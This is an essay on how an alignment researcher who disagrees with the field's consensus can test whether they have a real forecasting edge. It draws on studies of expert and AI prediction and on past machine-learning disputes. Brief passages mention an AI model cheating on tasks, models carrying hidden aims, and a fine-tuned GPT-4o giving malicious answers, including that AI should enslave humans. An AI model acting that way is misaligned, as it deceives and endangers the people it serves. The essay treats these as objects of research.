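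Real researchers can read each other's papers as well as watch each other's choices, so information cascades should be weaker where people publish most of their results. When a large majority holds a view, it is worth finding out how many of them have examined the evidence themselves.

### Incentives in alignment research

A few foundations and AI companies fund much of alignment research, so an idea that two or three grant-makers dislike may be hard to fund anywhere. Grants to newcomers are often short. One junior researcher wrote that needing to show visible progress on such grants had kept them producing papers longer than they now thought sensible.

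AI companies are also major employers in the field. Their staff can study models that outsiders can't, but an employee who concludes that the company's whole approach to safety can't work has little to gain by proving it. Companies also keep many results private, so an outsider may think nobody has tried an idea that a company has already tested and abandoned.

In late 2024 Wentworth argued that these pressures had led most of the field to work on the wrong problems. He compared the field to a drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because that is where he can see. In his story, one newcomer works on getting accurate reports of a model's internal knowledge, spends several months learning why this is hard, and leaves for policy work without any results. Another works on having AI systems debate each other and gets some small results, which keep them motivated and funded. If this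 happens often, the field fills up with people working on easy problems, whether or not those problems matter.

Wentworth also suggested that company leaders favour whichever theory of AI risk is most compatible with building AI quickly, and that most recruits lack the technical background to make progress on the hard problems. He wanted to recruit people with roughly the skills of a postdoctoral physicist, and to keep them mostly separate from the existing field.

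Some respondents disputed Wentworth's facts. He had blamed student clubs for bringing in undergraduates with too little training, but someone familiar with MATS, which pairs new alignment researchers with mentors, answered that undergraduates made up only about 20% of its recent participants.

Others questioned whether anyone knows which problems are the hard ones. Theorists have drawn up quite different lists, so a researcher who refuses to give up on a hard problem may be stuck on an irrelevant one. One critic thought that alignment research was out of touch with reality until people started experimenting on real models, and that waiting too long to do so was the field's biggest mistake.

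The most important reply to the interpretability sceptic was that superficial-looking work can turn out to be the first step towards a solution. Critics dismissed neural networks for years as shallow pattern-matching, and hardly anyone noticed an important early paper on how they improve with size. Wentworth agreed that interpretability might be another example. He thought 90% of it was poor, but that it could plausibly solve the core problems if the field had about ten times as long as it seemed to have.

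Wentworth's argument about who stays in the field is convincing because it doesn't require anyone to be foolish, and people can check it by asking former researchers what they tried. He also claims that many researchers flinch from hard problems and then invent reasons for avoiding them, and he declined to debate those reasons in his post. This claim is weaker because it would fit anyone who disagreed with him, including someone who was right.

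The pressures also differ by topic. A company loses customers if its models cheat on tasks or ignore instructions, so it has a good reason to find and fix those faults. It has much less commercial reason to study faults that would appear only in systems more capable than today's. A researcher who thinks the field has overlooked something is therefore more likely to be right if it concerns such future systems, though the claim will be harder to prove.

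### Questions to ask about a neglected idea

Suppose the sceptic suspects that when researchers explain how part of a neural network works, the explanation usually holds only for the exact model they studied. If so, tools that work on this year's models might miss a hidden aim in next year's. The sceptic's idea is to take 20 published explanations and check whether each still holds in the next version of the same model. A search turns up no study of this kind. These questions help to judge whether the field has missed something:

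| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Could many people have done this for a year or more? | Somebody has probably tried it | It may really be new |
| Would a success have earned them a paper, a job or a grant? | The lack of a published success counts against the idea | The lack of one means little |
| Would they have published a failure? | Nobody has tried it, or it worked and nobody noticed | Ask around before starting |
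| Could most of the field recognise a good result? | One study might change opinions | The field may stay wrong even after the study |
| Have the people who hold the usual view checked it separately? | Their numbers are strong evidence | Count them as only a few people |
| Does the explanation for the neglect make another prediction that proves true? | Keep the explanation | Look for a different one |

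Anyone can download successive versions of some models, so plenty of groups could have done this study. Its result would be a simple count that everyone in the field could understand. The reward for doing it is less certain. If 15 of the 20 explanations still hold, the result is dull. If only three do, it is important but will annoy many reviewers of interpretability papers. Earlier attempts may well be unpublished, because a company that reruns its tools on every new model has little reason to write up what it finds.

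If the sceptic polled 15 interpretability researchers, perhaps only three would ever have compared two versions of a model, and those three opinions would deserve most of the weight. The sceptic attributes the gap to how little credit researchers get for rechecking old results. If that is right, other rechecks of interpretability results should be rare too, and the sceptic could check this by spending an afternoon looking through recent conference papers.

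How much the lack of a published study should count depends mostly on how likely somebody was to publish one. Suppose the sceptic starts with a 40% chance that few of the explanations hold in the next version. Suppose also that somebody would have published this by now with a 50% chance if it were true, and that somebody would have published the dull result, that most of them hold, with a 10% chance if it were false. Finding neither study then lowers the 40% to (0.4 × 0.5) / (0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.9) = 27%. If the field were 95% likely to have published the important result, finding neither would lower it to about 4%. The three-year rule makes sense in a field that publishes that quickly, but Neal's fields were much slower.

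The sceptic can also check with little effort whether somebody has already done the work. When Yudkowsky found nothing online about very bright lights for winter depression, he paid $6 for a used collection of research papers in case his search had missed something. The sceptic could write to five people who run interpretability tools at AI companies, and test two of the explanations before committing to all 20. If three of the five reply that they have made this comparison and most explanations still held, the sceptic has avoided months of work.

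## Identifying and testing a source of advantage

Suppose the interpretability sceptic's letters and searches turn up nothing because nobody has checked whether published explanations of neural networks still hold in the next version of the same model. That is a reason to put less trust in the field's median of 30%, but not more trust in the sceptic's 2%. The sceptic hasn't seen the results of such a check either, and the right figure could as easily be 60%.

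The sceptic needs an edge to justify preferring their own estimate. It might come from information others lack, better analysis of information everyone has, weaker pressure to conform, more time spent on a neglected question, or an unusual combination of skills. People easily imagine that they have one of these, so it helps to know what evidence would show that they do.

### Information that others lack

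Someone who has seen evidence that the rest of the field hasn't should, on average, forecast better on the questions it bears on, but the gain is often smaller than it feels. Suppose a friend at an AI company tells the sceptic that auditors there tried the hidden-aims test in private and failed. Early failures are common, so such a failure might have a 60% chance of happening even if some group goes on to succeed by 2028, and a 90% chance if nobody does. The news then lowers a 30% chance of success to 22%, still far above 2%.

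OpenAI's record of its pretraining loss was more valuable. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text. The loss is the negative of the model's average logarithmic score on text it has not seen, so a lower loss means better predictions. Pachocki hesitated to publish the figures because they would help competitors judge OpenAI's position, but released them on 22 November in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Raschka welcomed them in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026) as rare evidence from a closed laboratory that pretraining was still improving.

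The figures cover 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5. Two days later, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reported METR's calculation from them. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, seven times as fast. OpenAI's staff could watch this happen, while everyone else had to wait about nine months. When LEAP's experts forecast the length of AI software tasks in April and May, someone at OpenAI could see a reason to forecast longer tasks that the experts could not.

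The advantage was probably smaller than the sevenfold change suggests, because outsiders had other clues. In a reply to METR in *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that public information largely explains the change. It was widely known that OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up pretraining, and its president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The explanation is plausible, but gw posted it after seeing the data. An outsider who had drawn the same conclusion in April and written down a forecast would have had much better evidence of an edge.

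Loss also leaves out much of what people want to forecast. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which released Anthropic's own loss curve on 4 December, notes that the loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to solve problems and write code. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3. Their losses were about the same, but o3 scored 149 for capability and GPT-4o scored 127, a difference due largely to reinforcement learning.

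OpenAI's researchers had an even longer lead on reasoning models, which work through a problem in words before answering. Pachocki (2026) writes in *An Alien Mind* that results in mid-2023 convinced them this kind of training would scale. The company released its first such model, o1-preview, in September 2024. But Pachocki adds that large training runs are experiments that sometimes surprise the company, and its staff did not foresee the Navier–Stokes solution. Their private information was more useful for predicting what OpenAI would build next than for predicting what those models would be able to do.

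People often mistake a fact that is new to them for one that others lack. A rumour the sceptic heard at a conference has probably reached most of the interpretability researchers too, in which case their 30% estimate already reflects it. The sceptic can check by asking a few of them whether they had heard it. If they hadn't, the sceptic should be able to name the fact, explain why it hasn't spread, and say what they would estimate without it.

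### Better analysis of shared information

Mayland gained an edge by reading the prize rules before forecasting the mathematics question, which anyone could have done. Anyone could also have made METR's calculation once OpenAI had published its data, but few people would have fitted lines to the chart. This kind of edge is easy to demonstrate because its owner can point to the step other people skipped, but it disappears quickly because they can copy that step.

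The sceptic could test whether their advantage comes from better information or better analysis by giving a colleague every relevant fact but not the conclusion. If the colleague reaches about the same estimate, the advantage was information. If not, they disagree about analysis, and only results can show whose analysis is better.

Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, similarly separated a lack of information from poor use of it, this time in AI models. They wrote questions about 4,760 scientific advances published between January 2024 and March 2026, and put them to six models, all now out of date. On a sample of 500 advances, they also let the models search the web for material from before their training ended. The searches improved the forecasts but left much of the error, so the models were also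 poor at using the information they had.

Given four technical routes to an advance, GPT-5.4 picked the right one 79% of the time. When asked whether an advance would happen by a certain date, it was right 49% of the time, below the 57% it would have scored by always answering "no". It was good at explaining how an advance might work but had no detectable ability to predict whether it would happen. Human researchers can make the same mistake when they have a detailed argument that an approach must fail. The argument makes them feel that they understand the question better than their colleagues do, even if they have no record of correct forecasts.

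### Independence, time and unusual skills

A researcher whose salary and reputation don't depend on a popular view finds it easier to reject that view. This helps only if the evidence is against the view, since a researcher can be free of pressure and still be uninformed. One way to detect pressure is to compare what people say publicly with what they say anonymously. Suppose interpretability researchers give the hidden-aims test a 30% chance of success in signed answers but 15% in an anonymous poll. Pressure is then probably inflating the public figure, and the sceptic disagrees with what these researchers believe less than it seemed.

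Dissenters mistakenly think they have this edge when they overlook their own incentives. A sceptic who has built a following by criticising interpretability may lose it by admitting that a tool works. Angry replies don't prove independence, because people with bad arguments receive them too. Better evidence would be that the sceptic had publicly accepted a result that hurt their own case.

Time can give a researcher an edge because most members of a field have thought about any given question only briefly. An expert may answer a survey question in a few minutes, so somebody who spends three months on it has a real chance of doing better. But those months must be spent on the question itself. Somebody with ten years in alignment research might have spent only an afternoon on whether explanations carry over between versions of a model. People can also spend months collecting arguments for what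 they already believed. If the researcher's estimate never changed while they studied the question, they probably haven't learned much that bears on it. They should also be able to answer factual questions about the topic that other specialists cannot, such as which published explanations anyone has tested on a second model.

A combination of skills helps when a question needs all of them. Radford Neal could improve statisticians' methods partly because he knew techniques that physicists had used for decades. Suppose one alignment researcher in 40 knows how financial auditors choose what to sample, and one in 50 can analyze a neural network's internals. If the skills are unrelated, only one researcher in 2,000 has both. That researcher might design a much better test for hidden aims, but only if choosing what to sample is what makes the test difficult. A physicist who moves into alignment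 also has a rare background, but it may be irrelevant. Specialists in each field can check whether the researcher has both skills. If auditors approve of the sampling and interpretability researchers approve of the measurements, the researcher probably does. If each group finds the part it understands weak, the researcher probably has no advantage in either field.

### How well researchers predict results

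All five kinds of edge should eventually lead to better predictions, but researchers rarely measure how good their predictions are. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) measured this for specialists in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI concerned with text. The specialists were shown pairs of ideas from conference papers, such as two methods for getting a model to ignore its safety training, and asked which had done better on most of the benchmarks in the paper.

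The human part of the study used 45 pairs from five topics, one of them alignment. Twenty-five researchers took part, five per topic, and 68% of them had published on their topic. They spent an average of nine minutes on each pair. The majority vote was right on 22 pairs, or 48.9%, which is about chance. Wen and colleagues also tested a version of GPT-4.1 that they had trained on 6,000 earlier pairs and that could look up older papers. It was right on 29 pairs, or 64.4%.

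A sample this small leaves a lot of room for luck. The experts' true accuracy on such pairs could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 63%, and the model's anywhere from 50% to 77%. The model is probably more accurate, but a lead of seven pairs isn't enough to be sure.

Wen and colleagues also picked out the most accurate researcher in each topic after seeing the results, and these five were right on 60.0% of the pairs. If five people each guess nine pairs by tossing a coin, the luckiest will be right about 69% of the time on average. The experts often agreed with one another, which reduces that figure a little, but 60.0% is still no sign that any of the 25 had an edge. A dissenter who becomes well known after a few correct predictions has been selected in the same way, so those predictions are no sign of an edge either.

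Wen and colleagues deliberately used difficult pairs. The trained model was right on 77% of the full set of 1,585, so the experts would probably have done better on that set too. Every idea was also good enough to appear in a conference paper, and much of a researcher's skill may lie in rejecting ideas that never get that far. Researchers may therefore have judgment that the study didn't measure, but it does show that someone can publish on a topic and still be unable to tell which of two plausible methods will work better. A researcher who claims experience as their edge needs some other evidence that it improves their predictions.

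A further test by Wen and colleagues suggests one bias to look for, a preference for mathematically complex ideas. When the more complex idea in a pair had done worse, the experts often chose it anyway.

### How opinions change when the work is done

Researchers often judge an idea by how colleagues react to the proposal. In *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), Chenglei Si and colleagues tested whether such judgments change once the ideas are carried out. In earlier work, NLP experts had rated a language model's ideas as more novel than those of other experts. The new study had 43 researchers carry out randomly assigned ideas from both sources, each spending more than 100 hours. Reviewers then rated the results without knowing where the ideas came from. Ratings of the model's ideas fell much more than ratings of the experts' ideas, and the model's lead disappeared. The final ratings were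 still opinions, but the reviewers could now see whether the method had worked.

*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (Li and Chen, 2026) found a similar weakness in judgments based on text alone. The study took 26 ideas that researchers had developed through experiments and compared them to rewritten versions that nobody had tested. A judge who read only the descriptions preferred the untested version in ten cases, and access to related papers did not prevent this. A polished proposal can therefore impress colleagues without being more likely to succeed.

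Before publishing *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues tested how well other alignment researchers could anticipate its results. The team had trained GPT-4o to write code with security holes without mentioning them. The model then began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, including saying that AI should enslave humans. The team showed the other researchers a long list of possible experimental results, with the real ones mixed in, and asked how surprising each would be. The researchers rated the real results as highly surprising.

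Mixing real and invented results was a good design, because people who know what happened tend to think they would have expected it. The survey is weaker evidence about researchers' judgment in general, because Betley and colleagues had reason to run it only after the results surprised them too. Researchers rarely survey colleagues about the many experiments that turn out as expected.

A researcher who had predicted this result in writing could claim some credit, but how much depends on their other predictions. Suppose the field gave it a 3% chance and the researcher gave it 30%. Under the logarithmic score, the researcher gains a lead of 2.3 over the field (ln 0.30 − ln 0.03). Each time the researcher and the field give those same probabilities and the predicted event doesn't happen, the researcher loses 0.33 of that lead. About seven such failures use it up, so a single famous success means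 little until the researcher also lists the warnings that proved wrong.

### Whether AI models predict experiments

AI models can make hundreds of predictions in an afternoon, so their skill is easier to measure than a person's. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) trained a small model on pairs of ideas from public leaderboards. It picked the better idea 77.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5, a far larger model without this training. In Wen and colleagues' study, GPT-4.1 was right on about half of the full set before training and 77% afterwards. Both models improved by training on thousands of past comparisons with known answers. Few researchers get so much feedback, which may be one reason the experts did so poorly.

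*Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models predict numerical results. Three models proposed 288 changes to machine learning programs, half meant to improve the program's score and half to worsen it. Five models then predicted the new score before anyone ran the change. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction right 82% of the time, and its predictions explained about half of the variation in the results (an R² of 0.49, where 1 is perfect). The weakest, Kimi K3, got the direction right 69% of the time, with an R² of 0.13.

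Even imperfect predictions like these can save a lot of work. Under a simple statistical model, someone who always runs their top-ranked idea gets, on average, √R² of the gain from the best available idea. For Opus 5.5, that is √0.49, or 70%.

Skill also varied widely from task to task. Opus 5.5 had an R² of 0.94 for programs that detect abusive comments but only 0.39 for programs that recognise dog breeds. GPT-6 Astra ranged from 0.81 on one task to 0.02 on another. If people's skill varies in a similar way, an alignment researcher who predicts training experiments well may have no edge on interpretability.

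The models' predictions were somewhat too bold, although Bansal and colleagues conclude that every model underestimated the size of the changes. When a score improved by two standard deviations, for instance, Opus 5.5 had typically predicted about 1.2. This comparison is misleading because a forecaster who can't tell which ideas will be spectacular successes should predict moderate gains for all of them, and will fall short on the few that do best. A fairer test starts from the predictions and looks at what followed. For each extra point of change that Opus 5.5 predicted, the real change was larger by only about 0.8 (0.49 divided by 0.61, the slope that Bansal and colleagues report). For the other four models the figure was about 0.6 to 0.7. Researchers who check their own forecasts can make the same mistake if they look only at the biggest surprises.

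### Predicting the field and predicting the truth

Research taste is the ability to tell, before the work is done, which problems and methods will prove worthwhile. It is hard to measure directly, so several recent studies use citations or researchers' later choices as proxies.

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, trained models on about 720,000 pairs of papers from the same field and year to predict which paper in each pair would have more citations. Their best model was right 82.7% of the time, slightly ahead of GPT-5.4 at 81.6%, and did just as well on papers published after its training period. Predicting citations is a real skill, but Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, cite earlier work showing that citations reflect author visibility, journal prestige and personal networks more than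 research quality.

A false claim can get hundreds of citations from people refuting it, and a careful check that confirms an old result may get almost none. Somebody could correctly predict that a new interpretability tool will get more citations than the sceptic's study of 20 old explanations without learning anything about whether the tool will find a hidden aim in next year's models.

Trehan and Chopra tried a different measure, giving eight models the results of a recent paper and two possible next steps, one recommended in that paper and one taken from a similar paper. Depending on the model, they chose the recommended step in both orders for 45% to 67.5% of the 80 pairs. In a small pilot, people chose it in 61% of 95 answers. Trehan and Chopra don't call the recommended step correct, because a model that consistently preferred the other one may have made a mistake or picked a better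 step, and only doing the work could show which.

*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared over 90,000 proposals, written by models that could search only papers from 2025 and earlier, with what whole research communities published in 2026. The proposals matched the new papers' ideas only 18% as well as those papers matched each other. Experts who did not know which proposals came from models gave the lowest ratings to those that resembled no human paper, which suggests that most of these were worse ideas rather than good ones the field had missed. However, the experts belonged to the same communities and were judging untested ideas, so they might also have undervalued an idea that their field was wrong to ignore.

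Someone who perfectly predicts what a field will do will also predict its mistakes. In 1970, a good judge of what engineers would do next would have correctly predicted that they would keep ignoring low-density parity-check codes. Such a judge is worth consulting about which project will lead to a job, but a researcher who thinks the field is wrong has to predict what experiments will show.

### A test with twenty experiments

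Researchers can measure this skill in themselves using experiments their group already plans to run. The sceptic would pick 20 experiments with results due within a few months, and write down what would count as success in each and how likely it is. A colleague who holds the usual view would do the same. Neither should see the other's probabilities until both lists are final, and someone else should judge whether each experiment succeeded.

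The experiments should be close to the subject of the disagreement, since skill on one kind of task may not carry over to another. They should also come from several projects. If all 20 test whether explanations hold in the same new model, one unusual feature of that model could decide them all, and the sceptic would in effect have made only one prediction. The two forecasters should agree beforehand on what to do if a team abandons an experiment, because teams are more likely to abandon experiments that are going badly.

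Suppose eight of the 20 succeed and the scores come out like this:

| Forecaster | Forecasts | What happened | Total logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic | 30% for 14 experiments, 70% for six | Three of the 14 and five of the six succeeded | −10.5 |
| Colleague | 60% for all 20 | Eight of the 20 succeeded | −15.1 |
| Imaginary forecaster who knew the overall success rate | 40% for all 20 | Eight of the 20 succeeded | −13.5 |

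The sceptic is well ahead of the colleague, but about a third of the lead comes from the colleague's general optimism. Anyone who believed that most experiments fail would have gained that much without understanding any of them. The rest, the sceptic's lead over the imaginary forecaster, comes from predicting which experiments would succeed.

To help identify the source of the lead, the two could forecast again after exchanging facts but before any results arrive. If the colleague then scores as well as the sceptic, the sceptic's advantage was information the colleague had lacked. Writing a short reason beside each forecast also helps. The sceptic may find that the forecasts based on having tried a method did well, while those based on a general argument against interpretability did no better than chance.

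An AI model can serve as a third forecaster at almost no cost. If it predicts results as accurately as the sceptic when given a description of each experiment, anyone can get equally accurate forecasts, and the sceptic has no useful edge on questions of this kind.

Twenty results are too few to prove a small edge, but they can reveal a large weakness such as constant pessimism. They also concern experiments that take weeks, while the hidden-aims test runs until the end of 2028. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, people's accuracy on short-term questions was almost unrelated to their beliefs about the long term. A good score would therefore be a reason to take the sceptic's doubts about particular methods more seriously, but only a weak reason to move from 30% towards 2%.

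## How past dissent in machine learning turned out

Some older disagreements in machine learning have had years to play out, unlike the question about hidden aims. In each case it matters what the dissenter first claimed, what the field thought at the time, and whether the dissenter's reason was correct, since a person can be right by luck.

### Neural networks before 2012

A neural network learns from examples by adjusting the strength of connections between many simple units. During the 1990s, most machine learning researchers moved to methods that were easier to analyse mathematically. Simard, Steinkraus and Platt, in *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis* (2003), recalled that in 2000 the organisers of the field's main conference had noticed that papers with "neural networks" in the title were more likely to be rejected.

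A small group that included Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun kept working on neural networks. They claimed that networks with many layers would learn the visual features that engineers were designing by hand. In 2012 Hinton and two students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, entered a network in a contest to label photographs. The right label was missing from its five best guesses for 15.3% of the images, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up, and most computer vision researchers soon switched to neural networks.

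The dissenters were only partly right about what had limited neural networks. From 2006, Hinton had argued that deep networks first needed to be trained one layer at a time on unlabelled data. The 2012 network skipped that step and relied on 1.2 million labelled images and fast graphics chips. Simard and colleagues had come closer in 2003, when they wrote that the most important practice was to get as large a training set as possible.

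### The scaling hypothesis

Sutskever later said that the ideas had all been there, but the field had lacked data, computing power and the conviction to combine them. *The Scaling Hypothesis*, a 2020 essay by the writer Gwern Branwen, quotes this remark and defends the bolder claim that simple networks trained on varied data at a large enough scale will keep gaining abilities, up to general intelligence, without much new theory.

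Gwern reasons from what a model must learn to predict the next character of a text. Before training, its uncertainty is eight bits per character, where one bit is the uncertainty of a coin toss. Learning which letters are common lowers this to about five bits, learning words to three or four, and learning how words fit into sentences to about two. People get to roughly 0.7 bits. To close the last part of the gap with people, a model has to keep track of who in a story is alive, or what happens to ice cream in a freezer, so better prediction eventually requires something like understanding.

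Gwern had long found this argument unconvincing because it did not show that anyone could afford the necessary scale. GPT-3 changed his mind in May 2020. It was 117 times larger than GPT-2, improved on it about as much as earlier trends predicted, and could learn new tasks from a few examples.

Most of the field remained unconvinced two years later. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022) asked researchers in natural language processing whether scaled-up versions of existing techniques could solve any important practical problem in their field, given the data and computing power that might exist this century. Only 17% agreed, but respondents guessed on average that 47% would, the largest such error in the survey. Anyone who judged the field's opinion from conversation would have thought it was evenly split.

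Larger models did keep improving, so the dissenters were right about the main point. The survey's statement was stronger than that and may still be false, because much of the ability of models such as o3 also comes from reinforcement learning.

Gwern's predictions about companies were less accurate. In 2020 Gwern thought it unlikely that GPT-3 would start an arms race. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (2022), Gwern predicted that the largest companies would be too afraid of bad publicity to let the public use powerful models directly. OpenAI released ChatGPT six months later and its rivals rushed to follow. In a note added later, Gwern called this "the most important wrong prediction" in the essay.

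One critic's argument against scaling was better than the conclusion it led to. In *larger language models may disappoint you*, nostalgebraist (nost, 2021) accepted that prediction would keep improving and that a perfect predictor of text would have most human abilities, but doubted that models would become smarter fast enough to matter. nostalgebraist expected them to get more reliable at what GPT-2 could already do but stay relatively weak at abstract reasoning, and predicted that "little will come of it".

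The argument was that prompts are a poor way to measure ability. A mouse shows that it knows a maze if there is food at the end, but a model trained to imitate text isn't rewarded for its best work. BERT-Large, a model 500 times smaller than GPT-3, did about as well as GPT-3 on most of the same tasks once researchers had trained it on examples. This part of the argument has held up. Reinforcement learning later supplied the missing reward, and models reasoned far better than most people had expected.

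### Claims that deep learning had hit a wall

In March 2022 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published an essay called *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*. He argued that making neural networks larger would not make them trustworthy reasoners, and that researchers needed to combine them with symbol manipulation, the explicit rules and logic of ordinary software.

Marcus wrote as a critic of the prevailing view, but the 2022 survey, conducted two or three months after his essay, suggests that much of the field agreed with him. Of those who took a side, 51% thought that some important problems would require structure designed by experts, which put the people who believed in scaling in a narrow minority. The survey also found that 30% expected funding and jobs in the field to fall by at least half within ten years.

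Marcus's forecast of stagnation was wrong. GPT-4 came out a year after his essay, and in 2026 an AI system solved the Navier–Stokes problem. His reasoning was partly right, since models still make confident mistakes and some of their best mathematical work relies on proof-checking software, which is symbolic. But the models that won gold at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad wrote their proofs in ordinary language.

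Others have repeated the claim. *Open Thread 422*, a 2026 post by the blogger Scott Alexander, mentions a magazine article claiming that AI was hitting a wall in September 2025, a year before the Navier–Stokes result. Someone who predicts a wall every year will probably be right eventually, because trends end. Such a forecast deserves credit only if it names a date and a level of ability that AI will not reach by then.

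### Hinton after 2012

Hinton's success with neural networks may not be a good reason to trust his later dissents. At a conference in Toronto in 2016 he said, "People should stop training radiologists now." He thought deep learning would obviously outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten, because reading a scan is a matter of recognising images. Most radiologists disagreed, but Ziad Obermeyer and Ezekiel Emanuel predicted in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that year that machine learning would displace much of radiologists' work.

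Ten years later, hospitals still compete to hire radiologists. The *New York Times* reported in May 2025 that the Mayo Clinic employed 55% more radiologists than in 2016. Hinton told the newspaper that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. Software did become good at reading many kinds of scan. The weak part of the argument was the inference that hospitals would therefore need fewer radiologists, who also carry out procedures, advise other doctors and take legal responsibility.

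The other dissent was technical. Hinton believed that standard image networks discard too much information about how an object's parts are arranged. In 2017, with Sara Sabour and Nicholas Frosst, he proposed capsules, which are groups of units that record an object's position and angle as well as its presence. Capsules did very well on handwritten digits, but they misclassified about 10% of the images in a standard set of small colour photographs, while the best ordinary networks misclassified about 3%. Most researchers lost interest within a few years. Paul Barham and Michael Isard of Google argued in 2019 that existing chips and software ran capsules very inefficiently, so the idea may never have had a fair test.

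### Yudkowsky's early doubts

Yudkowsky's record is mixed too. In 1999, as a teenager, he wrote that the most realistic date for an AI to improve itself far beyond human level was 2020, and that a war fought with nanotechnology would come before 2015. He brings up this forecast himself in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), where he also regrets that in an old argument with the economist Robin Hanson, he forgot how far AI might exceed his own claims. He had argued that AI designs could work across many fields without adjusting them for each, and systems such as GPT-3 went further in that direction than he had expected.

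He also doubted that the current kind of network would get very far. In 2023 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that GPT-4 had already gone further than he thought adding more layers would lead, and he agreed that his intuition had been wrong. People still argue about whether he originally claimed that neural networks would not do much, which was clearly mistaken, or that more layers alone would not produce AGI, which nobody can judge yet.

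### The Olympiad predictions

In late 2021 Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano looked for a near-term event about which their predictions differed. Christiano expected AI to improve fairly smoothly, while Yudkowsky expected sudden jumps. They chose the International Mathematical Olympiad, in which students have two days to solve six problems, and estimated the probability that an AI built before the contest would win gold under similar conditions in any year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano settled on 8% after studying old problems, and Yudkowsky said at least 16%.

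| Result | Christiano | Yudkowsky | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold by 2025 | 8% | 16% | 2 in Yudkowsky's favour (1 bit) |
| No gold by 2025 | 92% | 84% | 1.1 in Christiano's favour (about 1/8 of a bit) |

One bit of evidence doubles the odds, so an observer who had trusted the two equally could in principle give Yudkowsky twice the weight after a gold medal. A miss would have meant much less, because both expected one. It would take seven or eight misses to outweigh one gold.

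In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google reached gold by solving five of the six problems. Readers disagreed over whether this met every condition, but most thought it came close enough to count in Yudkowsky's favor.

Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) explains why AI models' results at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad were weak evidence of new ability. A coach of the US team rates Olympiad problems for difficulty on a scale that goes up to 50. A normal contest has two easy, two medium and two hard problems. In 2025, five problems were rated 25 or lower, which had happened only once before since 2000, and the sixth was rated 50. The models solved the first five and failed on the sixth. In May, Google had already announced a solution to a problem rated 30, harder than any of those five.

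Christiano had anticipated this. He explained in advance that much of his 8% came from the chance that one of four contests would happen to suit machines. He gave less than 4% to an AI solving the hardest problem, and said that he would change his mind less if an AI won gold without doing so. By that standard the medal is worth less than a full bit. (In 2024 Google's AlphaProof had solved a problem rated 40, but it needed days on some problems, not hours.)

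The medal also does little to settle the original dispute. If earlier systems could already solve problems of this difficulty, then the gold reflected greater reliability, which fits Christiano's view that progress is smooth at least as well as Yudkowsky's view that it comes in jumps. Yudkowsky made the more accurate forecast, but the result didn't support his reason for it.

Yudkowsky was cautious compared with some other people. A reader's play-money market put the chance of AI gold by 2025 at 58% until another reader bet it down to 40%, although superforecasters in the 2022 tournament put it at only 2.3%. A forecaster who had published 40% would have had a likelihood ratio of 5 against Christiano, or 2.3 bits. Christiano had invited Yudkowsky to name a higher figure for this reason, but Yudkowsky did not.

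### The biological anchors forecast

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, wrote a report on when AI would transform the world. *Biological Anchors*, an earlier post by Alexander, gives the report's forecast as a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Surveys of AI researchers at around that time gave a 50% chance of human-level machines by about 2060, so Cotra's forecast was somewhat earlier than the field's. Yudkowsky thought even her dates were too late.

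Cotra first estimated how much computation it would take to train such an AI, using a weighted set of comparisons with biology. These included the processing done by a human brain and that done by all animals' nervous systems over evolution. She then projected when somebody could afford that much computation, allowing for cheaper chips, bigger budgets and better algorithms.

Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026) compares these assumptions with later data. Cotra, and Tom Davidson in a 2023 update of her model, expected effective compute (the amount of computation multiplied by how efficiently algorithms use it) to grow 3.6-fold a year. It grew 10.7-fold. They were close on budgets and chip prices. The serious error was about algorithmic efficiency, which Cotra expected to rise 30% a year. It rose 200% a year, or tripled.

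An error in a growth rate compounds. If efficiency grows 3.0 times a year instead of 1.3, it is 2.3 times higher after one year and more than 4,000 times higher after ten. By contrast, when effective compute grows 10.7 times a year, a tenfold error in the estimate of the brain's processing moves the forecast date by only about one year. Critics spent a lot of effort on the comparisons with biology, though these affected the date much less than the growth rates did.

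The 30% came mainly from a single study of image classifiers. In 2019 the best design needed 44 times less computation than a 2012 network to reach the same accuracy, a gain of about 70% a year. Cotra suspected that progress on broader abilities would be slower, so she lowered the figure to 30%. She warned that she had spent the least time on this part of the model. Later work found that efficiency improves much faster on hard new tasks than on old, easy ones. With the measured growth rates, Davidson's version of the model gives 2030 instead of 2043.

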